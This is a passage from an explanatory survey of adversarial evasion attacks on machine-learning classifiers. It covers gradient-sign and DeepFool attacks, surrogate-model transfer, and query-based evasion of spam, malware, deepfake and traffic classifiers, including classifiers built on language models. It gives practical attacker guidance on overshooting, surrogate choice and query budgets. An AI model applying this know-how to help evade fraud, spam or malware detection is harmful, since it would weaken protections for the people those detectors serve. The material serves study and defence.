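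The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose a mail service gives a message 5 for "spam", 4 for "promotions" and 2 for "inbox". The difference between the "spam" and "promotions" weight vectors has length 0.5, and the difference between the "spam" and "inbox" weight vectors has length 6. Dividing each score gap by the matching length gives a distance of 1/0.5 = 2 to the "promotions" boundary and 3/6 = 0.5 to the "inbox" boundary, which is four times closer.

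The formula finds the smallest change that moves the input out of its current class. If the attacker wants one particular class, that class must outscore all the others at once, so the attacker again has to minimise a distance under several linear conditions.

### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single w. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed treating it as linear anyway. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss J at the original input and moves every feature by the same amount:

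δ = ε · sgn(∇J(x)).

This is the L∞ solution with the gradient in place of w. The attacker chooses the perturbation size ε in advance, and the method isn't designed to find the smallest perturbation that works. If the loss is linear, the method gives the best perturbation of size ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such attacks succeed because tiny changes add up over many features. If an input has n features and the average size of a weight is m, changing each feature by ε shifts a linear score by εmn. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 0.003 for three features and 0.784 for the 784 pixels of a small digit image. This comparison holds m constant, but weights may well shrink as features are added. If they shrink so that the L2 length of the weight vector w stays fixed, the shift still grows, typically in proportion to √n.

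Random noise is much less effective because most of its contributions to the classifier's score cancel out. Franceschi and colleagues calculate that noise must be roughly √n times as large as the best perturbation to have a small chance of changing a linear classifier's label, where n is the number of input values. For a 784-pixel image, that is about 28 times as large. Their predictions closely matched results on a linear digit classifier and on VGG-19, a large image network.

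The fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifts of the same size made a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They took this as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly, which they attributed partly to designers choosing components that make training easy.

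With more than two classes, the method is not exact even for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that one perturbation usually can't line up with the weights of every class.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to find the smallest perturbation instead of fixing its size. With two classes, DeepFool repeats three steps:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current point xᵢ, and treat the classifier as linear there.
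2. Move to the boundary of that linear classifier, using the L2 formula: xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².
3. Stop if the real classifier's label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new point.

With more than two classes, the attacker also picks the nearest pairwise boundary in each round. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. They compared the results with those of the fast gradient sign method, setting ε just high enough to fool each network on 90% of images. The table gives the average size of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's size in the same norm.

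| Network and images | DeepFool, L2 | Gradient sign, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ | Gradient sign, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, small photographs | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, small photographs | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

The L2 comparison favors DeepFool, because the gradient sign method is designed to keep the L∞ size small. In L∞, DeepFool's perturbations are still about two to three times smaller, but part of that gap must come from the gradient sign method using one ε for every image, including those that needed less. DeepFool was slower, taking 110 milliseconds per image on the first network, compared with 20 for the gradient sign method.

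DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation. For example, let f(x, y) = y − x², so that the boundary is a parabola, and start at (0, 1), where the score is 1. The gradient there is (0, 1), so DeepFool moves straight down and reaches the boundary at (0, 0), a distance of 1. The nearest boundary points are at (±0.707, 0.5), only 0.866 away. DeepFool misses them because its linear approximation at (0, 1) doesn't capture how the boundary curves up on both sides.

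Croce and Hein also point out that DeepFool's later steps ignore the original input, so the attack tends to go further than necessary. Their own attack pulls each step back towards the original, and whenever it succeeds, it moves a tenth of the way back and tries again. On the parabola, even this would fail from (0, 1), because the gradient points straight up everywhere on the vertical line through that point. They also allow restarts from random nearby points, which would give the attack a chance to leave the line. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) instead shrinks the size limit when the current input fools the classifier and raises it when it doesn't. None of these methods guarantees the best answer. According to Croce and Hein, finding the exact minimum is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case.

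Gradient descent may not reach the boundary of some curved classifiers. Han and Rubinstein trained two support vector machines with RBF kernels on the same toy data, and both classified every test point correctly. They differed in γ, which controls how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance. With γ = 100, gradient descent moved two test inputs to the boundary. With γ = 10,000, the score was nearly flat over large regions, and the same inputs either moved away from the boundary or needed far more steps to reach it.

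### Three different assumptions about linearity

In a description of an attack, "the linear assumption" can mean that the surrogate is linear, that the target is linear, or that the target's boundary is nearly flat near a particular input. Evidence for one of these claims may be only weak evidence for the others.

An attacker can make the surrogate linear by choosing logistic regression or a linear support vector machine. The calculations in the worked example are then exact, but only for the surrogate, and a perturbation that stops at the surrogate's boundary may not reach the target's. How well the attack transfers depends largely on how closely the two models' gradients align.

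An attacker may have to guess whether the target is linear. SpamAssassin's classifier is linear, and the Amazon service that Papernot and colleagues attacked apparently was too. If the target is linear, a direction that works for one input works for all of them, although how far each input must move still varies. The attacker can benefit from this without a linear surrogate, since neural-network surrogates also worked against Amazon's service.

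The third assumption is much weaker. Franceschi and colleagues define a boundary as "locally approximately flat" using two numbers, γ (unrelated to the one above) and η. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest boundary point. Within a distance η of x, the boundary must stay within γ·r of the flat surface that touches it at that point. If r = 1 and γ = 0.1, the boundary can deviate from that surface by at most 0.1 on either side. If γ = 0, the boundary is exactly flat in that region, and the whole boundary is linear only if η is also infinite. Some attackers without a surrogate rely on this assumption when they estimate a direction from the target's answers. That direction may be useless for a different input, where the boundary can be just as flat but tilted another way.

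The evidence that neural networks are nearly flat in this sense is mixed. Franceschi and colleagues show cross-sections of an image network's boundary that curve very little, but they took these along random directions, and an attacker doesn't move at random. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks whose output consists of many linear pieces. It found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the output is less linear in the gradient sign direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, but the finding only rules out the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. A path made of many short pieces with similar slopes is still almost straight, so the number of pieces doesn't show whether a linear approximation is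 good enough for an attacker. DeepFool's success within a few rounds suggests that it often is, at least for the older image networks in these experiments.

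## When an attack computed on the surrogate also fools the target

A surrogate attack transfers if the change that lowers the surrogate's score also lowers the target's score far enough to fool it. For two linear models, a short calculation shows whether this will happen. For other models the calculation is only approximate, so researchers measure how often attacks transfer.

### The angle between the two gradients

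Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure transfer by the target's loss on the attacked input. Let ℓ be the target's loss and ℓ̂ the surrogate's. For a small perturbation δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x).

The attacker would like to move along ∇ℓ but can compute only the surrogate's gradient, ∇ℓ̂. With an L2 budget of ε, the best step on the surrogate is δ = ε·∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖₂. Putting this step into the approximation gives

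increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · (∇ℓ̂·∇ℓ)/‖∇ℓ̂‖₂ = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would achieve ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂, so cos θ is the share of that effect which the surrogate attacker keeps. At a cosine of 1 the attacker loses nothing, at 0 the attack has no effect, and below 0 it backfires.

The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so transfer depends on the length of the target's gradient and the angle between the two. An attack may therefore transfer well from one model to another but badly in the opposite direction, even though the angle is the same both ways.

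If the target is linear, the score falls by exactly ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos θ, taking the loss of a spam message to be minus its score. Let D be the target's own L2 distance from x to its boundary. The attack gets there when

ε ≥ D / cos θ.

With a cosine of 0.5, the attacker has to move the input twice as far as an attacker with full access would, and with a cosine of 0.2, five times as far. With random noise, the attacker would have to move a 784-pixel image about 28 times as far.

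### The worked example against a target

The surrogate in the earlier example had weights (2, −1, 0.5) and gave the input (1.5, 0.5, 1) a score of 2. Suppose the target has weights (1.8, −0.6, 1.0) and b = −1.2. The target's score for the same input is 2.7 − 0.3 + 1.0 − 1.2 = 2.2. The dot product of the two weight vectors is 3.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 4.7, and their lengths are 2.291 and 2.145. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 4.7/(2.291 · 2.145) ≈ 0.956, which corresponds to about 17 degrees.

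The surrogate's L2 perturbation, (−0.762, +0.381, −0.190), brings the surrogate's score to 0 but lowers the target's by only 1.79, to 0.41, so the target still classifies the message as spam. The attacker would have to lengthen the perturbation by 23% to reach the target's boundary.

Most of that 23% comes from the distance to the target's boundary, which is 2.2/2.145 = 1.026 away from the input, 17.5% further than the surrogate's boundary at 0.873. Moving in a slightly wrong direction adds another 4.6%. So an attacker can move in almost the right direction and still fail by stopping too early.

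The other two norms show this even more clearly:

| Norm | Surrogate's perturbation | Target's score afterwards | Extra length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.762, +0.381, −0.190) | 0.41 | 23% |
| L∞ | (−0.571, +0.571, −0.571) | 0.26 | 13% |
| L1 | (−1, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 22% |

For an L∞ attack, only the signs of the surrogate's weights matter, and here all three match the target's. For an L1 attack, only the most heavily weighted feature matters, and it is the same in both models. In both cases the attack moves the input in the best direction for the target and falls short only because it doesn't move the input far enough.

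The L1 attack is riskier, however, because it changes only the first feature. If the target ignored that feature, so that its weights were (0, −0.6, 1.0), the L1 perturbation would have no effect. The L∞ perturbation would still lower the target's score by 0.91, because it also changes the other two features.

### Why attackers overshoot

DeepFool's usual margin of 2% would leave the target's score at 0.37 in this example. An attacker who never queries the target can't find out that a 23% margin is needed, so it makes sense to go as far past the surrogate's boundary as the budget allows. With an L2 budget of 2, the surrogate's score drops to −2.58 and the target's to −1.90. Demontis and colleagues call this a maximum-confidence attack, rather than a minimum-distance one, and use it throughout their experiments because it transfers better.

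In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much overshoot real models require. They trained pairs of neural networks on handwritten digits and moved each image in the direction of an adversarial example computed on one of the two. On average, the first network's boundary was an L2 distance of 1.64 from the image, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first along the same line. An overshoot of about 20% would therefore cover the average gap, close to the 23% in the toy example. Their attack's budget of 5 was ample. The gaps were much larger when the attacker computed the direction on a support vector machine, and they think this was probably because of how their implementation handled multiple classes.

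Overshooting also makes up for a poor direction. If the budget is five times the distance to the target's boundary, any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.2 is good enough. Tramèr and colleagues prove that up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α with the gradient, provided the input has that many features. For a cosine of 0.2, that is 25 directions, and the attacker needs to find only one. In their experiment with two fully connected networks, an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. Between two convolutional networks, the figures were 15 and 2.

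Overshooting the surrogate's boundary requires a bigger change to the input. Adding 23% more harmless words weakens a spammer's advertisement, and an attacker whose largest allowed change barely reaches the boundary cannot overshoot it.

### Why a simpler surrogate can work better

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors behind transfer. Two of them appear in the formula: the length of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. The remaining one is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker retrained it on a different sample of the same kind of data. They measure it as a variance,

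V(x, y) = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²,

where the averages run over surrogates trained on different samples. If V is large, the attacker may be exploiting an accident of one training set, which the target has no reason to share.

Their main experiment used classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others, and the attacker never queried the target. For each of several learning algorithms, they trained a complex version, which could fit its training data closely, and a simpler one with stronger regularisation (typically a penalty on large weights). The two versions had similar accuracy on ordinary images, but attacks computed on the simpler versions transferred better on average.

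A complex surrogate has a bumpy loss. Gradient descent finds a dip close to the original image, where a small change is enough to fool the surrogate, but the target may have no dip there. A smoother surrogate takes a larger change to fool, and that change is more likely to fool the target too. Smoothness also makes a model harder to fool when it is the target, because its gradient is smaller. An attacker should therefore not choose the surrogate that is easiest to fool.

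The researchers then repeated the test with only 20% of the surrogate data, or 1,180 images. Attacks from the simpler surrogates still transferred about as well, which supports the 2013 result from 100 PDF files. As in that experiment, the surrogate data came from the same collection as the target's and used the same features. Distinguishing an 8 from a 9 is also much simpler than most real classification tasks.

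A second experiment, on Android malware, largely confirmed these findings, except that random forests, which combine many decision trees, were much harder to fool than they had been with digits. An L2 attack on a digit image changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross a decision threshold in every tree. In one tree, for example, a node assigned an image to a class according to whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The malware attack could add at most 30 of 5,000 features, so it did not affect most trees.

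Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, obtained a simpler surrogate by stopping its training early. They saved a copy of an image network after each pass through the training data and computed attacks on the saved copies. On a set of small photographs, attacks on a fully trained surrogate reduced the accuracy of a separately trained network of the same design to 15.6%, while attacks on the best early copy reduced it to 2.2%. Against GoogLeNet, which has a different design, they reduced accuracy to 26.6% and 5.6% respectively. The gains were smaller on larger photographs, and one of the five surrogate designs sometimes did slightly worse when undertrained. For most attacks, the same copy worked best against every target, so an attacker could choose it by testing on their own models.

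Demontis and colleagues stress that their comparison holds only between models trained with the same algorithm, so it does not show that a linear model makes a better surrogate than a neural network. A surrogate can also be too simple. *NetGuise* (2026) disguises network traffic from the classifiers that censors use to block it, and compares two neural networks as surrogates. The larger one, UniNet, produced more reliable attacks on all the censors tested. Attacks computed on the smaller one, FastFlow, transferred poorly to more complex targets, especially transformers, the type of network behind language models.

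### How well alignment predicts transfer

In the digit experiment, attacks computed on surrogates came closer to matching a full-access attack when the surrogate's gradients aligned better with the target's. Alignment is quick to compute because it doesn't require running an attack, but it requires the target's gradient, so a black-box attacker can't use it to choose a surrogate.

*The Scissors Effect* (2026) studied a popular technique for improving transfer, which randomly resizes the image before each gradient computation. Alignment at the original image was not significantly related to whether the technique changed the outcome for that image in any of the eight surrogate–target pairs tested. The attack took ten steps, and only the first started from the original image. Measurements taken at every step were more informative.

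*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a paper on attacks against radar systems, tracked the alignment between one surrogate and three targets during attacks. Alignment rose for roughly the first eight steps and then fell considerably. The attack that kept the best alignment did not have the best transfer rate. The cosine formula describes a single small step well, but attackers usually take many steps and finish far from where they started.

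### A linear attack on models that are not linear

Tramèr and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no trained surrogate at all. The attacker averages the images in each class and moves every image along the difference between the two averages, towards the opposite class:

r = −ε · y · δ/‖δ‖₂, with δ = ½ · (average of class +1 − average of class −1).

The attack is designed for linear models, since an accurate linear classifier usually has weights that point roughly along this difference. With ε = 4, the researchers applied it to four classifiers that told handwritten 3s from 7s:

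| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected neural network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 76% |

A quadratic classifier has a curved boundary because it can use products of pixels as well as the pixels themselves, but it lost almost as much accuracy as the linear one. A classifier such as a neural network converts an image into internal features and then applies a linear rule to them. Tramèr and colleagues prove that some attacked images are certain to fool such a classifier if shifting the image along the difference in averages shifts the internal features mainly along their own difference in averages. The quadratic and fully connected models met this condition. The convolutional network did not, and it was also the hardest to fool.

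They then built a dataset where transfer fails, to show that it isn't inevitable. They marked two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels therefore identifies the digit perfectly, but neither pixel alone gives any information about it, because each is equally likely to be positive or negative for either digit.

The linear model could not use the mark and kept relying on the digit's shape, while the quadratic model relied on the mark. An attacker could fool the linear model with an ordinary gradient attack and the quadratic model by flipping the signs of the two central pixels, but neither attack worked on the other model. On the original images, more than 60% of attacks had transferred between the two types. Both models remained easy to fool, so an attacker could not have predicted the failed transfer from the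 linear surrogate's accuracy or the target's weakness.

The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether real data ever behave this way. Milder versions seem likely. For example, a spam filter might treat an attachment as harmless from a known sender but suspicious from a stranger, which no single weight for "attachment" can represent.

### Language models that classify network traffic

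Linear surrogates did well in a July 2026 test against language models, which are a very different kind of model. The targets in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples* read a written description of a network connection and decide whether it is normal or part of an attack. The attacker changed only features that the sender of the traffic controls. The success rate is the share of connections that the target classified correctly before the change and got wrong after it.

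*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* reports mean success rates of 0.505 with a logistic-regression surrogate, 0.501 with the tree-based XGBoost, and 0.496 with a small neural network, averaged over eight combinations of dataset and language model. The surrogates differed much more on individual targets. Logistic regression did better than XGBoost against one target (0.422 versus 0.303) and worse against another (0.404 versus 0.594). An attacker who could not query the target would not know which surrogate would work better.

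The size of the change had surprisingly little influence on the success rate. With the XGBoost surrogate, raising the limit on each feature from 1% to 50% of its range increased the average success rate from 47% to 58% on one dataset and from 71% to 76% on another. If the attack worked by pushing inputs towards a decision boundary, a limit fifty times as large should raise the success rate far more. Some of the attacks may therefore succeed because the language models give unstable answers whenever many numbers in the description change slightly. If so, the choice of surrogate would hardly matter.

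*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares each attack with random noise of the same size, because only the difference between their effects shows that the surrogate supplied a useful direction.

The traffic experiment gives some evidence that direction matters. A greedy attack, which at each step changed the one feature with the greatest effect on the surrogate, fooled the language models far less often, and on one dataset only 0.5% of the time. As in the L1 example, the feature that matters most to the surrogate may matter little to the target. The greedy attack beat the gradient attack only once, against a tree-based target that agreed with the surrogate on 98% of ordinary inputs.

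Otherwise, agreement on ordinary inputs is a poor predictor of whether an attack will transfer. A neural-network target agreed with the surrogate on 81% to 88% of inputs, depending on the dataset, yet the gradient attack fooled it only 1% to 22% of the time. The language models agreed with the surrogate on only 25% to 68% of inputs, but their average failure rates ranged from 29% to 69%. Two classifiers can give the same answers while relying on different features of the input, and an attack transfers only if it disrupts features that both rely on.

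### One image surrogate or several

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred transfer attacks on images under the same conditions. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range, or about 6%. The surrogates in the table are convolutional networks, and the targets are four vision transformers that the attacker did not use. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 attacked images that the model misclassified.

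| Attack | Own surrogates | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step, one surrogate | 49.2 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 18.7 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps, one surrogate | 99.6 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum, one surrogate | 99.9 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| Ten steps with momentum, four surrogates | 99.4–100 | 32.2 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 65.3 |
| OPS, one surrogate | 99.8 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 |

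Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the attack's success rate on the surrogate but lowered it on the target. A single step treats the surrogate as linear, a crude approximation, but ten steps fit the perturbation to details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, reduces this overfitting.

Attacking four surrogates at once more than doubled the success rate on every transformer, although it remained well below the 99% or more on the surrogates themselves. A little geometry shows why an ensemble helps. Suppose each surrogate's gradient has a cosine of a with the target's gradient and s with every other surrogate's. If the attacker averages k such gradients of equal length, the average has a cosine with the target's gradient of

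a / √(1/k + (1 − 1/k) · s).

With a = 0.2, s = 0.2 and four surrogates, the cosine rises from 0.2 to 0.32, because the parts specific to each surrogate partly cancel. If the surrogates closely resemble one another, with s = 0.8, it rises only to 0.22. The diversity of the surrogates therefore matters more than how many there are. Wang and colleagues found that an ensemble of variants of a single network did much worse than one of four different networks, and they attribute this to its lack of diversity.

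OPS, the most successful attack in the table, applies the same idea to one surrogate. It computes gradients through many random transformations and perturbations of the input, so that accidental features of the surrogate average out.

### Malware and deepfake detectors

Transfer rates for malware are closer to those of the basic image ensemble. *REPLICANT* (2026) altered malicious programs until they evaded a surrogate detector, then submitted them to other detectors. Of these programs, 44.7% evaded a target with a different design but the same features, and 42.5% evaded one with the same design but different features.

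The researchers also tried transferring the method of attack instead of the finished file. They used the surrogate to train a program to choose which alterations to make, then ran the program on each file against the target. Within twenty queries it evaded a detector of a different design 87.4% of the time, and after about two queries it was already evading the detector more often than the finished files did. An attacker who can make even a few queries is thus much more likely to succeed with this method, but it leaves several versions of the same file in the target's log.

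*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* points out that a low transfer rate may only mean that the attacker chose an unsuitable surrogate, so it is not good evidence that the target is secure. The right choice of surrogate also depended on the attack. For one attack, it mattered more whether the surrogate and target had the same backbone, and for another, whether they were trained on the same data.

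### Robustly trained surrogates

Adversarial training defends a model by including adversarial examples in its training data, but it can also make the model a better surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image networks this way and compared some of them with ordinarily trained versions of the same designs. They computed attacks on four small networks of each kind and tested those attacks on eight larger networks of each kind, again with a limit of 16/255.

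In tests by Awad and colleagues, ordinary targets kept 26.6% accuracy against attacks from adversarially trained surrogates and 32.9% against attacks from ordinary surrogates. The difference was much greater for adversarially trained targets, which kept 13.2% accuracy against attacks from adversarially trained surrogates and 48.1% against attacks from ordinary ones. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, and so to share weaknesses. Their figures include mistakes the targets would have made without an attack, so comparing surrogates on the same targets is safer than comparing the two kinds of target.

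Attacks computed on a more robust surrogate do not necessarily transfer better, though. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended networks by how well they withstood a direct attack and found no consistent relationship with how well attacks computed on them transferred. The correlation lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. An attacker may gain by choosing an adversarially trained surrogate, but has little reason to look for the most robust one.

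### Tests that overstate transfer

Both image studies used the common limit of 16/255. In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities* warned that such a large change may damage an image enough to confuse many classifiers, whether or not they share a weakness with the surrogate. It recommends a limit of 4/255 for the main test. It also recommends targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, because general damage rarely does that.

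The table shows the average success rate, in percent, of attacks computed on ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional surrogate, and tested on three other networks. The figures come from *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. The basic attack takes repeated steps in the direction of the gradient's sign.

| Test | Basic attack | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, limit 16/255 | 6.2 | 71.9 |
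| Any wrong label, limit 4/255 | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| One particular label, limit 16/255 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| One particular label, limit 4/255 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

OPS continued to fool its own surrogate at least 95% of the time in all four tests, so the attack itself had not failed.

The two studies also report different results for OPS under the permissive test. With the same type of surrogate and the same limit, it fooled ViT 90.6% of the time in Wang and colleagues' benchmark and 65.0% of the time in *Shared Vulnerabilities*. Part of the gap may arise because Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer, while *Shared Vulnerabilities* uses only images that every network classified correctly before the attack. The two teams may also have used different versions of the networks.

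The stricter tests also weaken the case for copying the target's architecture. When the surrogate and target were both ResNet-50 but only one was adversarially trained, none of seven attacks succeeded more than 6.4% of the time at 4/255. Knowing the target's architecture may therefore not help an attacker much without knowing how its owner trained it.

How much the warning matters depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to know whether two models share a weakness should use the small limit. An attacker doesn't care whether an image succeeds through a shared weakness or through general damage, as long as the image still serves the attacker's purpose. A spammer, for example, can change a message as much as they like if it still sells something, and that limit can't be measured in pixels.

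### When a linear surrogate is enough

A linear surrogate is the natural choice when the target is linear and uses the same features. SpamAssassin is such a target, and the Amazon service that Papernot and colleagues attacked apparently was too. The alignment between surrogate and target is then the same for every input, and two accurate models will often agree on the signs of the most important weights. The attacker's main remaining problem is moving the input far enough to cross the target's decision boundary, which overshooting the surrogate's boundary solves.

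A linear surrogate can also be enough for a nonlinear target if individual features carry much of the information, as with the ordinary 3s and 7s. The attacker should then spread the change over many features, so that a few wrong weights don't ruin the attack, and needs a large budget. The traffic results suggest that a linear surrogate can match more complex ones even against language models, but they are weaker evidence that the surrogate's direction was right because they don't include a comparison with random noise.

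A linear surrogate gives poor attack directions when the target depends on combinations of features, as with the marked digits, or on features that the surrogate lacks. It is also risky when the attacker can change only one or two features, has little room to overshoot the surrogate's decision boundary, or needs one particular wrong label. For photographs, even convolutional networks gave poor directions for attacking transformers until the attacker combined several networks or averaged over many transformations, so there is little reason to expect a linear model to do better.

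An attacker can detect some of these failures without querying the target by testing the finished attack on a few models of other types trained on the same data. If it fails on most of them, the linear model probably does not capture something that more flexible models use.

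## What an attacker without a surrogate must ask the target

Some attackers have no usable surrogate. A bank's fraud detector learns from transactions that outsiders never see, so an attacker may have no comparable training data. The target may also use features that the attacker can't guess, such as Proofpoint's sender reputations. Other attackers have a surrogate, but attacks developed on it don't transfer to the target.

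An attacker can use a surrogate to work out which way to move an input and roughly how far. Without one, the attacker has to learn both from the target's answers. A small edit can change a hard label only near the decision boundary, so the attacker has to query inputs close to it. To learn what one change does, the attacker must also keep the rest of the input the same.

### Reconstructing a linear target

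In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an attacker needs to evade a linear classifier. Their attacker, a spammer, knows the features, can submit any input, sees only hard labels, and starts with one flagged input and one legitimate one. The spammer wants an input that passes the classifier and is as close as possible, in weighted L1 distance, to the message they would ideally send.

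Suppose the target is the classifier from the earlier worked example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The attacker has the flagged input (1.5, 0.5, 1) and the legitimate input (0, 1, 0).

1. The attacker turns the flagged input into the legitimate one, a feature at a time, until the label changes. Lowering the first feature to 0 is enough, so its weight must be positive.
2. Repeated halving shows that the label changes when the first feature is 0.5. The attacker moves it one unit further, to −0.5.
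3. From there, the attacker measures how far each other feature must move to bring the "spam" label back. The second must fall by 2 and the third must rise by 4, so their weights are −1/2 and 1/4 of the first.

The result, (1, −0.5, 0.25), is the true weight vector divided by 2 and describes the same boundary. The attacker can now use the distance formula as they would with a surrogate.

An attacker who takes L halving steps for each of D features needs roughly D · L queries, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of features. For 1,000 features and 10 steps per feature, that is about 10,000 queries.

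Yes/no features are harder because the attacker can't adjust them gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature ever affects the label is NP-complete, but the attacker doesn't need to know which features do. Lowd and Meek's second algorithm starts from a legitimate message and moves it towards the ideal spam by undoing single changes or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes the filter. When no such step remains, the message differs from the ideal spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes.

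They tested this algorithm on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The table gives the median number of queries.

| Words the attacker could change | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| The 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

The resulting messages were usually within 17% of the lowest possible cost and never more than 50% above it. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a single word that changed the label, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they expect an attacker who knows the domain to need far fewer queries. Still, sending even 9,000 test emails for one advertisement, many of them only a few words apart, would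 be very conspicuous.

### Evasion without reconstruction

An attacker needs only one good input, so it doesn't have to map the whole boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) uses this to extend the analysis beyond linear targets. A linear classifier makes both classes convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a class stays inside it, but the paper's results require only one convex class. For example, an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a sphere around normal data has a convex legitimate class.

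Suppose the flagged class is convex and the attacker measures changes by L1 distance. The inputs within a given distance of the ideal message form a diamond with 2D tips, where D is the number of features. Each tip changes one feature. If the target flags every tip, it also flags everything between them, because the class is convex, and the attacker must try a larger distance. If any tip passes, the attacker has an input that works and can try a smaller distance.

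Here L is the number of times the attacker must narrow the range of possible costs. If the lowest evasion cost is between 1 and 16 and the attacker wants to get within 10% of it, L is 5. With 1,000 features, the search then takes at most 2 · 1,000 · 5 = 10,000 queries.

| Target and measure of size | Queries, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| Linear target, L1, by reconstruction | L · D |
| Convex flagged class, L1 | L + √L · D |
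| Convex legitimate class, L1 | D⁵, also ignoring logarithms |
| Convex flagged class, L2 | Exponential in D in the worst case |

The second row describes a refined version of the search, which saves queries only when the attacker wants high precision. With the constants from the proof, it needs at most about 14,000 queries in the example above, compared with 10,000 for the simple search. For a precision of 1%, L rises to 9, and the limits are about 14,000 queries for the refined search and 18,000 for the simple one.

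The last two rows require too many queries to be practical for large inputs. With 1,000 features, D⁵ is 10¹⁵. For L2, even finding a perturbation at most twice the size of the smallest one can take more than 10⁶² queries. That bound applies to the worst-case target with a convex flagged class. A linear target remains easy in L2 because the attacker can reconstruct it and apply the formula.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a near-optimal result against every target with a convex flagged class in fewer than D queries, where D is the number of values in an input. A photograph of the usual size for these experiments, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, has 150,528 values. Attacks on image classifiers use far fewer queries than that, but without this guarantee.

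Both analyses assume that the attacker can query any combination of feature values. A spammer has to write an actual email for each one, and may get noisy answers or none. In the diamond search, every query differs in one feature from the message the attacker wants to send. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attacker's intentions much easier to infer.

### Clusters and paths near a neural network's boundary

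If a neural network returns soft labels, the attacker can estimate its gradient from small differences in the scores. The survey *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to compare the score at an input with the score a short step away, repeat this in many random directions, and average the results. Hard labels rarely change over such a short step unless the input is at the decision boundary, so an attacker who sees only hard labels must first find an input there.

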